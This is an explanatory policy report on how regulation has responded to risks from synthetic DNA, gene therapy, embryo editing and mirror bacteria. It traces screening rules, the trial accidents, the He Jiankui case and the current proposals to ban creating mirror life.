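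In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, proving that a virus that has died out in nature can be brought back if its sequence survives. Much of the work took place at the CDC, so officials had little reason to treat it as a lapse. Officials added the reconstructed virus to the list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories may hold only with government authorisation. The listing controls who may have the virus but does not cover orders for other DNA. The government barred federal funding for bringing back extinct pathogens 21 years later, in July 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that this is one of seven types of research covered by that month's gain-of-function ban.

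In January 2018 David Evans and his colleagues in Canada published their synthesis of horsepox, a close relative of smallpox that is not itself on the list of regulated pathogens. Virologists had thought viruses that large were too difficult to build. The White House began a review of its screening guidance that year, held several meetings and let the review lapse. The health department restarted it in August 2020 and finished in October 2023.

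A drug company paid for the horsepox work, so American rules that depend on federal funding, including the latest one, would not have applied to it.

### The companies move first

A few companies began screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, near Seattle, tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In June 2006 a journalist from The Guardian, using an invented company name, had a 78-base fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, since the whole genome has about 185,000 bases, but the story embarrassed the industry. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, both to prevent misuse and to steer legislators away from more laws like the one on smallpox.

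Companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. In 2009 one trade group was finishing a code of conduct under which experts would examine doubtful matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies withdrew the plan within about two months. That November, five companies, including the two manufacturers, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol requires members to screen every order and customer, have an expert review possible matches, and keep records for eight years.

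### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US biosecurity board had already advised the government in December 2006 to make common screening standards compulsory and to let federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which they could revise as the science changed and which required no new regulator.

The health department's 2010 guidance covered double-stranded DNA and was meant to catch any stretch of 200 bases that best matched a regulated pathogen or toxin. Some companies complained that this was a lower standard than they already met. Others, such as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, thought it right to start with something cheap and adaptable. A modest standard also made technical sense, because the US National Academies had found that year that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether it would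 make an organism dangerous. A rule could therefore define the danger only by listing known pathogens.

The 2023 guidance, which was still voluntary, shortened the stretch to be screened to 50 bases and extended screening to RNA, single strands, and harmful sequences from organisms not on any regulatory list. It also applied to makers of benchtop synthesis machines and the scientists who use them.

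Concern about AI then prompted a federal screening requirement, which the three viruses had not. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed about two weeks after the 2023 guidance appeared, called for the requirement to cover federally funded research. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) presents the measure as a way to manage the risks of AI. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared that they followed the framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded scientists and institutions make up about three-quarters of American customers, so the rule would have reached most of the market.

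The framework had little chance to work. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before federal agencies had produced the technical standards and tests it called for. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's start date, he signed the order suspending gain-of-function funding. The same order told officials to revise or replace the framework by August. They were 15 months late, which left companies unsure what the government required.

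The replacement, dated 5 November 2026, is stronger. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that companies must now run every order of 50 or more bases through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, rather than just declare that they comply. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the software has not cleared, except for limited offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

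*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the policy, quotes several American experts who welcomed it with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology regretted that the policy binds only federally funded scientists, though he hoped that companies would start to screen all their customers. They may well do so, since running two screening systems is a nuisance, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

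### Legislation in Congress and abroad

Only a law can bind those companies. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening.

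The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not passed. A House bill on the same subject, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) tracks, has been in committee since 31 August. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NTI is already asking the next Congress to merge them.

The industry is not holding up compulsory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in favour of it in June 2026, along with Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Mehta and Hopkins blame gridlock, since Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever and disputes between committees can sink even popular ones.

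| Place | Measure | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Condition of federal funding | Phasing in until October 2027 |
| United States | Senate and House bills | Would be law | In committee |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Published |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Would be law | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |
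| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would be law | Stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

The European proposal goes furthest. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is, and allow fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue.

### The four dates

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 2002 | Wimmer's team makes poliovirus |
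| Salience | 2006 | The US biosecurity board reports on synthetic pathogens |
| First serious harm | No harm yet | No known attack has used synthetic DNA |
| First binding rule | 2024 | The US framework, tied to federal funding |

The 2004 smallpox law could count as both the point when the risk became salient and the first binding rule, but it covers only one virus and does not require any company to check orders. The first binding rule could also be dated later than the 2024 framework, because that framework hardly operated. If the new policy works as planned, the response lag will be about 21 years.

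### Why the rules stayed voluntary

Cost is part of the answer. Suppose an expert's review of a flagged order costs $40. That would be less than a tenth of the price of a 1,000-base gene when it sold for $470, but half the price at $80. Companies told the health department in 2020 that screening was becoming a larger share of their costs as gene prices fell. Under a voluntary system, companies that screen carefully also have to compete with any that avoid the expense, which is why many responsible firms now want a law.

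Fear of foreign competition is a reason to leave firms alone, because customers might turn to suppliers in countries with no rules. China has no national guidance on screening, although BGI and other large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that under a universal American rule, companies that refuse to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. This argument is persuasive if the rule applies to imports. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there.

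The lack of victims surely mattered as well, but accidents at trusted laboratories in 2014 led to a funding pause within months even though nobody fell ill. The poliovirus, influenza and horsepox experiments led mostly to meetings. The accidents showed that safeguards had failed, while the experiments showed only what skilled scientists could do if they chose.

But recombinant DNA had not harmed anyone either, and NIH imposed rules on its grantees within two years of the Berg letter. The government had the same power over purchases of synthetic DNA, but took 18 years to use it after its own advisers recommended doing so. The most important difference may be that biologists in 1974 had stopped their experiments and wanted rules so that they could start again. DNA sales were never paused, so the companies and their customers lost nothing from the delay, and the companies' own screening made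 the problem look less urgent.

Officials had enough time to act. If the price of DNA is a fair guide, the danger grew slowly enough that a response that took several years could catch up with it.

### What the lack of attacks can show

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it has worked. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely followed the guidance, and by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders. No known attack has used synthetic DNA in the 24 years since the poliovirus experiment.

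This record is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the chance of an attack had been 10% a year, the probability of 24 years without one would have been only 8%. But if the chance had been 1% a year, that probability would have been 79%, so it is hard to tell from the record whether the risk was 1% or zero. For an attack that might start a pandemic, 1% a year would be far too high. The early years are also weak evidence about the present, because synthetic DNA was more expensive then and fewer people could use it.

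We also can't tell from the record why there were no attacks. Screening may have deterred or stopped people, or perhaps hardly anyone tried, because there are other ways to obtain a pathogen and turning DNA into a weapon takes practical skill that written instructions don't supply. Chan and colleagues describe a trial with 153 participants in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' performance on laboratory tasks related to making viruses. According to a later analysis they also cite, this skill barrier is overstated.

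If 80% of companies screen well, they may still stop fewer than 80% of attempts, because a customer with bad intentions can choose the supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) nevertheless set a 2030 goal of "more than 80%" of companies, combined with secrecy about which suppliers are lax. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to improve screening, and they accept that technical change may one day make screening less useful, in which case they would have to fund something else.

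If the danger turns out not to be real, companies will have spent money on unnecessary checks and some scientists will have waited longer for their orders. That burden is modest compared with a ban on research, and officials can reduce it by narrowing the list of sequences, as they did in 2024 after scientists objected to the first draft of the framework. Gronvall, who supported the cautious start in 2010, still considers screening necessary, but only one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

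## Gene therapy and embryo editing: learning from harm to a few people

Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells, has caused accidents that people could learn from, whereas officials and DNA companies have had no attack with synthetic DNA to study. It killed a volunteer in 1999 and caused leukaemia in five children treated in trials that began around then. Conditions for the waiting strategy were about as good as they could be, because in both cases doctors knew exactly which patients had received the treatment and could find out what had gone wrong.

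Gene therapies change body cells, such as those of the liver or blood, so patients do not pass the change on to their children. When an embryo is edited, its cells copy the change as they divide. The cells that later make eggs or sperm usually carry it too, so the person's descendants can inherit both the intended change and any editing mistakes.

### The trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy had regulators from the start. The NIH committee set up for recombinant DNA reviewed proposed trials in public, and the FDA also had to approve them. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* quotes a 1995 NIH review that still found "significant problems" in all basic aspects of the field.

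That year the committee considered a trial at the University of Pennsylvania for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a disease in which an inherited shortage of a liver enzyme lets ammonia build up in the blood. James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, and his colleagues put a working copy of the gene into a disabled adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds. They wanted to find a safe dose and did not expect the treatment to help the participants. Eighteen adults with mild forms of the disease took part in six groups, and the last group received 300 times the dose of the first.

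The team originally planned to treat dying newborns, who had the most to gain. It switched to adults partly because they could consent for themselves, and partly because doctors would find side effects hard to recognise in babies who were already dying. Some committee members objected to exposing people with mild disease, and to infusing the virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions, and the researchers agreed to put the virus into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to use the liver route, but nobody told the committee.

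The last of the 18 participants was Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona whose diet and drugs kept his disease mostly under control. He received the highest dose on 13 September 1999. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced. His immune system had reacted so violently to the virus that his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

### The warnings the researchers missed

Under its written plan, the trial would stop if a single patient had a serious toxic reaction. FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) charges that Wilson did not stop the trial after two patients showed serious signs of liver damage. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's death, he told the university's ethics board that all participants had "remained well". He had also agreed with the FDA that any man in the trial would be the third patient in his group, because men with the disease might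 be more fragile, but Gelsinger was the second patient in his group.

There had also been warning signs in animals. Monkeys given the same virus had suffered liver failure, as Seachrist reported in BioWorld, and some had developed the clotting disorder that contributed to Gelsinger's death. The consent form did not mention this. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000), officials at Wilson's institute replied that two monkeys that died were in unrelated studies and that a third, which survived with liver damage, had received a far larger dose than any patient.

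The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999) reports that the researchers admitted they should have told the FDA sooner about two earlier patients who became very sick, but said nobody could have predicted Gelsinger's reaction. They may have been right, since *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes that another participant received the same top dose and survived. But the stopping rule did not require anyone to predict the reaction. If the researchers had followed it, the trial would have halted before Gelsinger's turn, at least until regulators had looked at the liver results.

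Wilson also had money at stake. He had founded a company, Genovo, that held the rights to market his discoveries and paid his institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995 and let it continue with restrictions. A draft of the committee's minutes included the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version left it out. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson received stock worth about $13.5 million. Wilson denied that money affected the study, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

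The FDA shut down all the institute's trials in January 2000. That March, the FDA and NIH announced that sponsors of gene therapy trials would have to submit their plans for monitoring safety, and that researchers would meet regularly to share safety data. The university closed the institute in 2002 and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules the next year. In 2005 the university, Wilson and two colleagues reached civil settlements with the Justice Department.

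### Leukaemia in the immune-deficiency trials

Boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) lack a working immune system and usually die in infancy without treatment. Doctors in Paris and London took stem cells from the boys' bone marrow, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and returned the cells. *Genetics of SCID* counts 11 children treated in Paris from 1999 and 10 in London from 2001, but *Gene therapy for PIDs* counts nine in Paris.

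| | Paris | London | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children treated | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Gained a satisfactory supply of T cells | | | 17 |
| Developed leukaemia | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Died of leukaemia | | | 1 |

T cells are the immune cells these boys lack. The leukaemias appeared two to six years after treatment, and chemotherapy cured four of the five children.

A retrovirus inserts its genetic material into a patient's DNA at a place that doctors can't choose. In four of the five cases it landed near *LMO2*, a gene that can drive the growth of T cells, and the virus's genetic switch turned that gene on. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* notes that scientists had widely discussed this kind of cancer before the trials but that nobody had reported a case. Experience with other diseases would not have shown whether the risk was real either. By 2013 doctors had treated more than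 40 patients with another immune deficiency, according to *Gene therapy on the move*, and although many of them received similar viruses, none was then known to have developed leukaemia.

Regulators responded quickly. As *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* recounts, the first case came to light in August 2002. After the second, in January 2003, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the halt in April, after its advisers discussed safeguards for patients with life-threatening diseases. Researchers then removed the switch from the viruses. *Development of Safer Gene Delivery Systems* reviews this and other changes. In a later trial, nine boys with the same disease received a redesigned virus, and none had developed leukaemia when the researchers reported on them in 2014.

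### Was this successful trial and error?

Gene therapy went through a long slump. Investors and researchers lost interest in using adenoviruses to treat the liver, and Europe did not approve its first gene therapy until 2012. The United States approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also describes a baby boy born in 2024 with a dangerous metabolic disorder. His doctors in Philadelphia made a CRISPR therapy for him alone that corrected one letter of his DNA.

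Those results support calling it a success. More than 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy studies by February 2000, and Gelsinger's was the first death that investigators directly attributed to the treatment. Investigators found the cause of each accident, and researchers used what they learned to make later treatments safer.

The leukaemias fit this description well. Nobody knew how often the virus would cause cancer until patients had received it, and for a boy without a well-matched donor, even a one in four chance of a usually curable leukaemia could be better than the alternative. The trials were also small. If the first case takes two years to appear, a treatment given to ten children a year will have reached about 20 by then, while a medicine given to 100,000 people a year will have reached 200,000. At the rate in these trials, almost 48,000 of those 200,000 would develop leukaemia.

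Gelsinger's death fits much less well. It taught researchers something about the highest doses, but results in monkeys and earlier patients had already given them reason to pause and investigate. The lesson also did not last entirely. Undark reports that in 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried his CRISPR therapy.

More people may have died because of the slump than because of the accidents, since patients with fatal diseases waited longer for treatments that now exist, but nobody can say how many died waiting. The accidents can't explain the whole delay, because gene therapy was already making slow progress before 1999 and the FDA's general halt on retrovirus trials lasted only about three months.

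### From CRISPR to edited babies

CRISPR, which scientists turned into a gene-editing tool in 2012, uses a guide molecule to find a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. It made editing an embryo cheap enough for an ordinary laboratory to try. In early 2015, as rumours spread that someone had edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published calls for restraint. One group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar. That April a Chinese team reported the first edited human embryos. It used embryos that could not develop into babies, and the edits mostly failed or hit the wrong places.

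In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired. In their statement, the organisers accepted laboratory research on embryos but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The same month, the US Congress barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start such a pregnancy. In 2016 Britain's fertility regulator approved embryo editing for research only.

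In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A court later disclosed a third child. He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because the fathers had the virus. But clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the children to risk for little medical benefit. There is also no proof that the edits protect them from HIV, as Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) points out.

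### Why a shared norm did not stop him

Nearly every scientific body that had considered the question opposed what He Jiankui did, and China's own academy had co-hosted the summit, but the summit's organisers could not punish anyone. China's health ministry had banned implanting genetically altered embryos in 2003, though its rules set no specific penalty.

The norm also left room for interpretation. In 2017 a report by the US National Academies had accepted that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it to support his application for ethical approval. The court found that his team had forged ethical review documents. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm, and there was no obvious authority to report him to.

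The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA had held, but the scientists who followed it expected to resume work soon. Scientists who wanted to edit embryos could not expect a pause to end soon, and the first to go ahead could expect to become famous.

### Laws and calls for a moratorium

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China then amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

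In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a global moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. They proposed that governments commit to allowing none for a fixed period, after which each country could decide for itself. Opponents thought a moratorium would be hard to enforce and hard to lift. Governments never agreed on one. In 2020, an international commission set out the conditions a first use would have to meet, and in 2021 a WHO committee recommended a way for people to report illicit work. The third international summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that nobody had yet established the safety of heritable editing.

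Many European countries already had legally enforceable rules. Japan had only guidelines, which prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos but set no penalty for violations, as Science Japan explains. On 17 July 2026, its parliament passed a law under which offenders face up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Scientists may still do basic research if they submit their plans to the government 60 days ahead. South Africa's research ethics council moved toward looser rules in 2024, when it issued guidelines that included a section on heritable editing. It withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patients' advocates objected, and is now consulting the public.

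### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, three American companies with plans to edit embryos, drew attention in 2025. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that Bootstrap considered starting human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules. Bootstrap closed in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics had closed by the following spring. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing, carries a report that attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the company's tests on cells in New York.

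The founders have a reasonable argument. Piquard (2026) reports in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that Lucas Harrington of Preventive says treatment in adulthood often comes too late to reverse the damage. Gene therapies can also cost millions of dollars per patient, while Harrington once estimated that editing an embryo might cost a few thousand.

But very few couples need embryo editing. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a three in four chance of escaping the disease, so a clinic can usually test several and implant a healthy one. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, though perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa are at risk of passing on sickle cell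 disease. A speaker from another company told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that because so few couples need editing to avoid disease, he saw it as useful only for enhancement, such as having a smarter child. Intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing, and nobody knows which edits would raise it.

Experts also disagree about when editing might be ready. The same speaker thought that with enough money someone could do it abroad in 12 to 24 months. In 2025, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, estimated three to five years. Three professional societies for cell and gene therapy, which called for a ten-year moratorium that May, said the necessary research would take much more than a decade.

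In 2026, a Columbia University team edited human embryos using base editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* reports few unwanted changes, but most of the embryos were mosaics, whose cells did not all carry the same edits. When the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein, the embryos stopped developing. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says clinical use would be premature. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, fears that the work has broken the "gentleman's agreement" that had limited such research in American universities.

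Mosaics are a problem because a clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo. Suppose one cell in five carries the wrong edit and the clinic tests five cells at random. The chance that all five look correct is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

American law still blocks edited pregnancies, but Congress has to renew the ban every year, and the ban does not bind a company that goes abroad. Preventive has explored working in the United Arab Emirates, and a journalist told KQED that embryo editing is legal there. Wits University states that no country has a law explicitly permitting heritable editing. Both claims can be true, since a country may have no law forbidding the practice. In October 2026, two bioethicists writing in JAMA called for standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing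 advances* (2026).

### Could people correct a mistake in embryos?

| Date | Gene therapy | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| First expert warning | 1972: two scientists oppose early trials in patients | 2015: scientists call for restraint |
| Salience | 1982: a US presidential commission reports on it | 2015: the Washington summit and debate in Congress |
| First serious harm | 1999: Gelsinger's death | None confirmed |
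| First binding rule | 1985: NIH sets requirements for trials in patients | 2015: the US ban on considering trials |

The embryo column starts with CRISPR, but in 1997 a European treaty had already banned heritable genetic changes in humans, before anyone had a practical way to make them. The United States, Britain and China never joined the treaty.

Gene therapy had binding rules 14 years before the first death, so its record does not support waiting until someone is hurt to create a regulator. The FDA could close Wilson's trials within four months because it already had the legal power and the inspectors. China introduced criminal penalties for embryo editing about five years after the risks became salient, and Japan did so after 11 years, though some countries, including Germany and Canada, had criminal bans before CRISPR existed.

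Embryo editing shares some of the features that made gene therapy correctable. Only three edited children are publicly known. Unlike an infection, an edit passes only from parent to child. Someone with an edit in one of their two copies of a gene passes it to half their children on average, so if everyone in the family has two children, there will be about one carrier in each generation. Carriers could also use embryo testing to avoid passing it on. An edit would become very hard to remove only after many people had inherited it.

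Harm from embryo editing is much harder to detect than harm from gene therapy. Gelsinger fell ill within a day, and the boys who developed leukaemia did so within six years, but an edited child might develop a disease at 50, and doctors might not connect it with the edit. Scientific American notes that nobody has reported health problems in the twins and that some people take this as evidence of safety, but it is very weak evidence. Even if editing made half of all such children seriously ill, there would be a one in eight chance that all three edited children stayed well. Researchers could learn more by following the children for life, but the children never agreed to take part and have good reason to want privacy.

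Continued restraint does little harm for now, because most couples at risk can use embryo testing. It would do more if editing became reliable, especially to couples in Africa and India who have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. A company that treats a few of these couples under a regulator's supervision could produce useful evidence, but one that sells enhancement to thousands of parents could have a large business before the oldest child is old enough for late effects to appear.

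## Mirror life: a line drawn before the capability exists

When a gene therapy trial goes wrong, it harms the patients in it, and doctors can stop before treating anyone else. Some biologists fear that the harm from a mirror bacterium could not be stopped this way, because the bacterium could multiply and spread in the wild. Nobody has made one, and several scientists who once hoped to make one now want to prevent it.

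Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property chemists call chirality. An enzyme that evolved to bind one form of a molecule usually does not bind the other. Known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones.

In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. The cell would work as well as the original, just as a clock built in reverse still keeps time. Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and a cell would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

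### Why natural defences might fail

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, describes the danger. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally kills them, but to do so it must recognise their molecules, largely by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria that entered a body might therefore multiply unchecked. They would need no special adaptation to their host, so they might infect a very wide range of animals and plants.

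Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Most antibiotics would also fail. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that doctors would have only a few drugs that work regardless of molecular handedness.

Adamala and colleagues argue that soil, water and living bodies contain enough nutrients without handedness to feed a mirror bacterium, even though much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow well on such nutrients. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the means to digest ordinary sugar.

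Whether a mirror bacterium would spread depends on how fast it grows and how fast it dies. Suppose an ordinary bacterium doubles its numbers every day while viruses and predators kill half of them, so the population stays level. Its mirror version gets little food and takes a week to double, but nothing kills it. After 30 weeks, each original mirror cell would have become about a billion. If something killed half of the mirror cells each week, the population would not grow.

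Nobody can measure either rate for an organism that does not exist. The signatories wrote only that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, IFLScience reported.

### The warning of December 2024

The first warning came much earlier, in a 1992 letter to *Science* that Smith (2025) quoted in *Opening remarks* to a workshop. Its author expected mirror life to have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life and urged scientists to think about this before getting started. The letter had little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two grants for work that included designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The European Union and China have also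 funded mirror-life projects, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

That same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, including work on the risks of mirror life (Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). By 2024, many of the researchers who had attended a 2019 National Science Foundation meeting on mirror life had changed their minds.

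That December, 38 scientists published the *Science* paper along with a 299-page technical report. They included two Nobel laureates and experts in immunology, ecology and plant disease. Two of the signatories, Kate Adamala and John Glass, acknowledged in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had themselves worked towards a mirror cell. Most of the group had doubted at first that the danger was serious.

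The signatories thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Two fields are moving towards it. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules, and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once someone can assemble an ordinary bacterium that way, the same method should work with mirror parts. The capability could arrive sooner than forecast if AI speeds up either field.

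The signatories asked for a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to support it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and suggested monitoring sales of the chemical units of mirror DNA. They proposed no new limits on other work with mirror molecules.

They did not make an exception for organisms with built-in safeguards. A designer could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but another scientist could then remove that dependence fairly easily. They also doubted that mirror antibiotics or mirror viruses could rescue whole ecosystems, because nobody could spread them widely enough.

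### What followed

The British government held an expert roundtable in January 2025. Its advice note, *Mirror life*, distinguishes research on mirror components from research on anything that can copy itself. The next month, participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed an appeal against creating mirror life. Conferences in Paris, Manchester and Washington followed that year.

A UNESCO bioethics committee then called, at least in draft, for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though UNESCO cannot enforce one. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended a global forum to agree on "red lines". The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose members include Chinese, American, European and African experts, is preparing recommendations for governments.

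Funders have gone further than governments. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have either ruled out funding research aimed at mirror life or told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. No country is known to have passed a law against creating mirror life.

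In July 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed an American strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026) explicitly rejects waiting until the risk becomes salient, because containment would be impossible once the knowledge had spread. In November RAND also published a basic introduction for officials, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which suggests that many of them have yet to hear of the problem.

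### Where to stop

Banning all mirror chemistry would be simple but wasteful. The body's enzymes break down ordinary protein drugs quickly but have trouble with mirror versions, so mirror drugs could last longer and provoke fewer immune reactions. A mirror cell would offer much less: it might make mirror molecules cheaply, but chemists can already make them in other ways. The dispute is mostly about the steps between making mirror molecules and building a mirror cell.

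| Step | Progress so far | Who would stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Short mirror proteins and DNA | Routine | Almost nobody |
| Mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA | Made | Almost nobody |
| Mirror ribosome | Parts made | Some scientists |
| Mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Not made | Adamala and colleagues |
| Mirror cell that can reproduce | Not made | Almost everyone in the debate |

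Ribosomes assemble the proteins in a cell. Without a mirror ribosome, chemists have to join the units of a mirror protein by chemical synthesis, which currently limits chains to about 200 units, according to the Centre for Future Generations. A mirror ribosome would make longer proteins from genetic instructions, perhaps including the parts of more mirror ribosomes.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the Washington workshop, records the disagreement over this step. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Biologists already use a mixture of purified parts that makes proteins outside a cell. If a mirror version could copy itself, someone might enclose it in a membrane and have something close to a living cell. Joel Schneider, another participant, replied that large technical hurdles might still separate a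 mirror ribosome from an organism.

Some invented numbers can illustrate why people agree about the cell but not about the ribosome. Suppose mirror bacteria would save drug companies $10 billion, and their spread in the wild would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Building them is worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster is below one in 10,000, which nobody could show today. Now suppose a mirror ribosome is also worth $10 billion, and mirror bacteria, once built, have a one in ten chance of causing the disaster. The ribosome is worth making if it raises the chance that someone builds the bacteria by less than one in 1,000. That is plausible if Schneider is right about the hurdles, but very doubtful if Ellington's shortcut would work.

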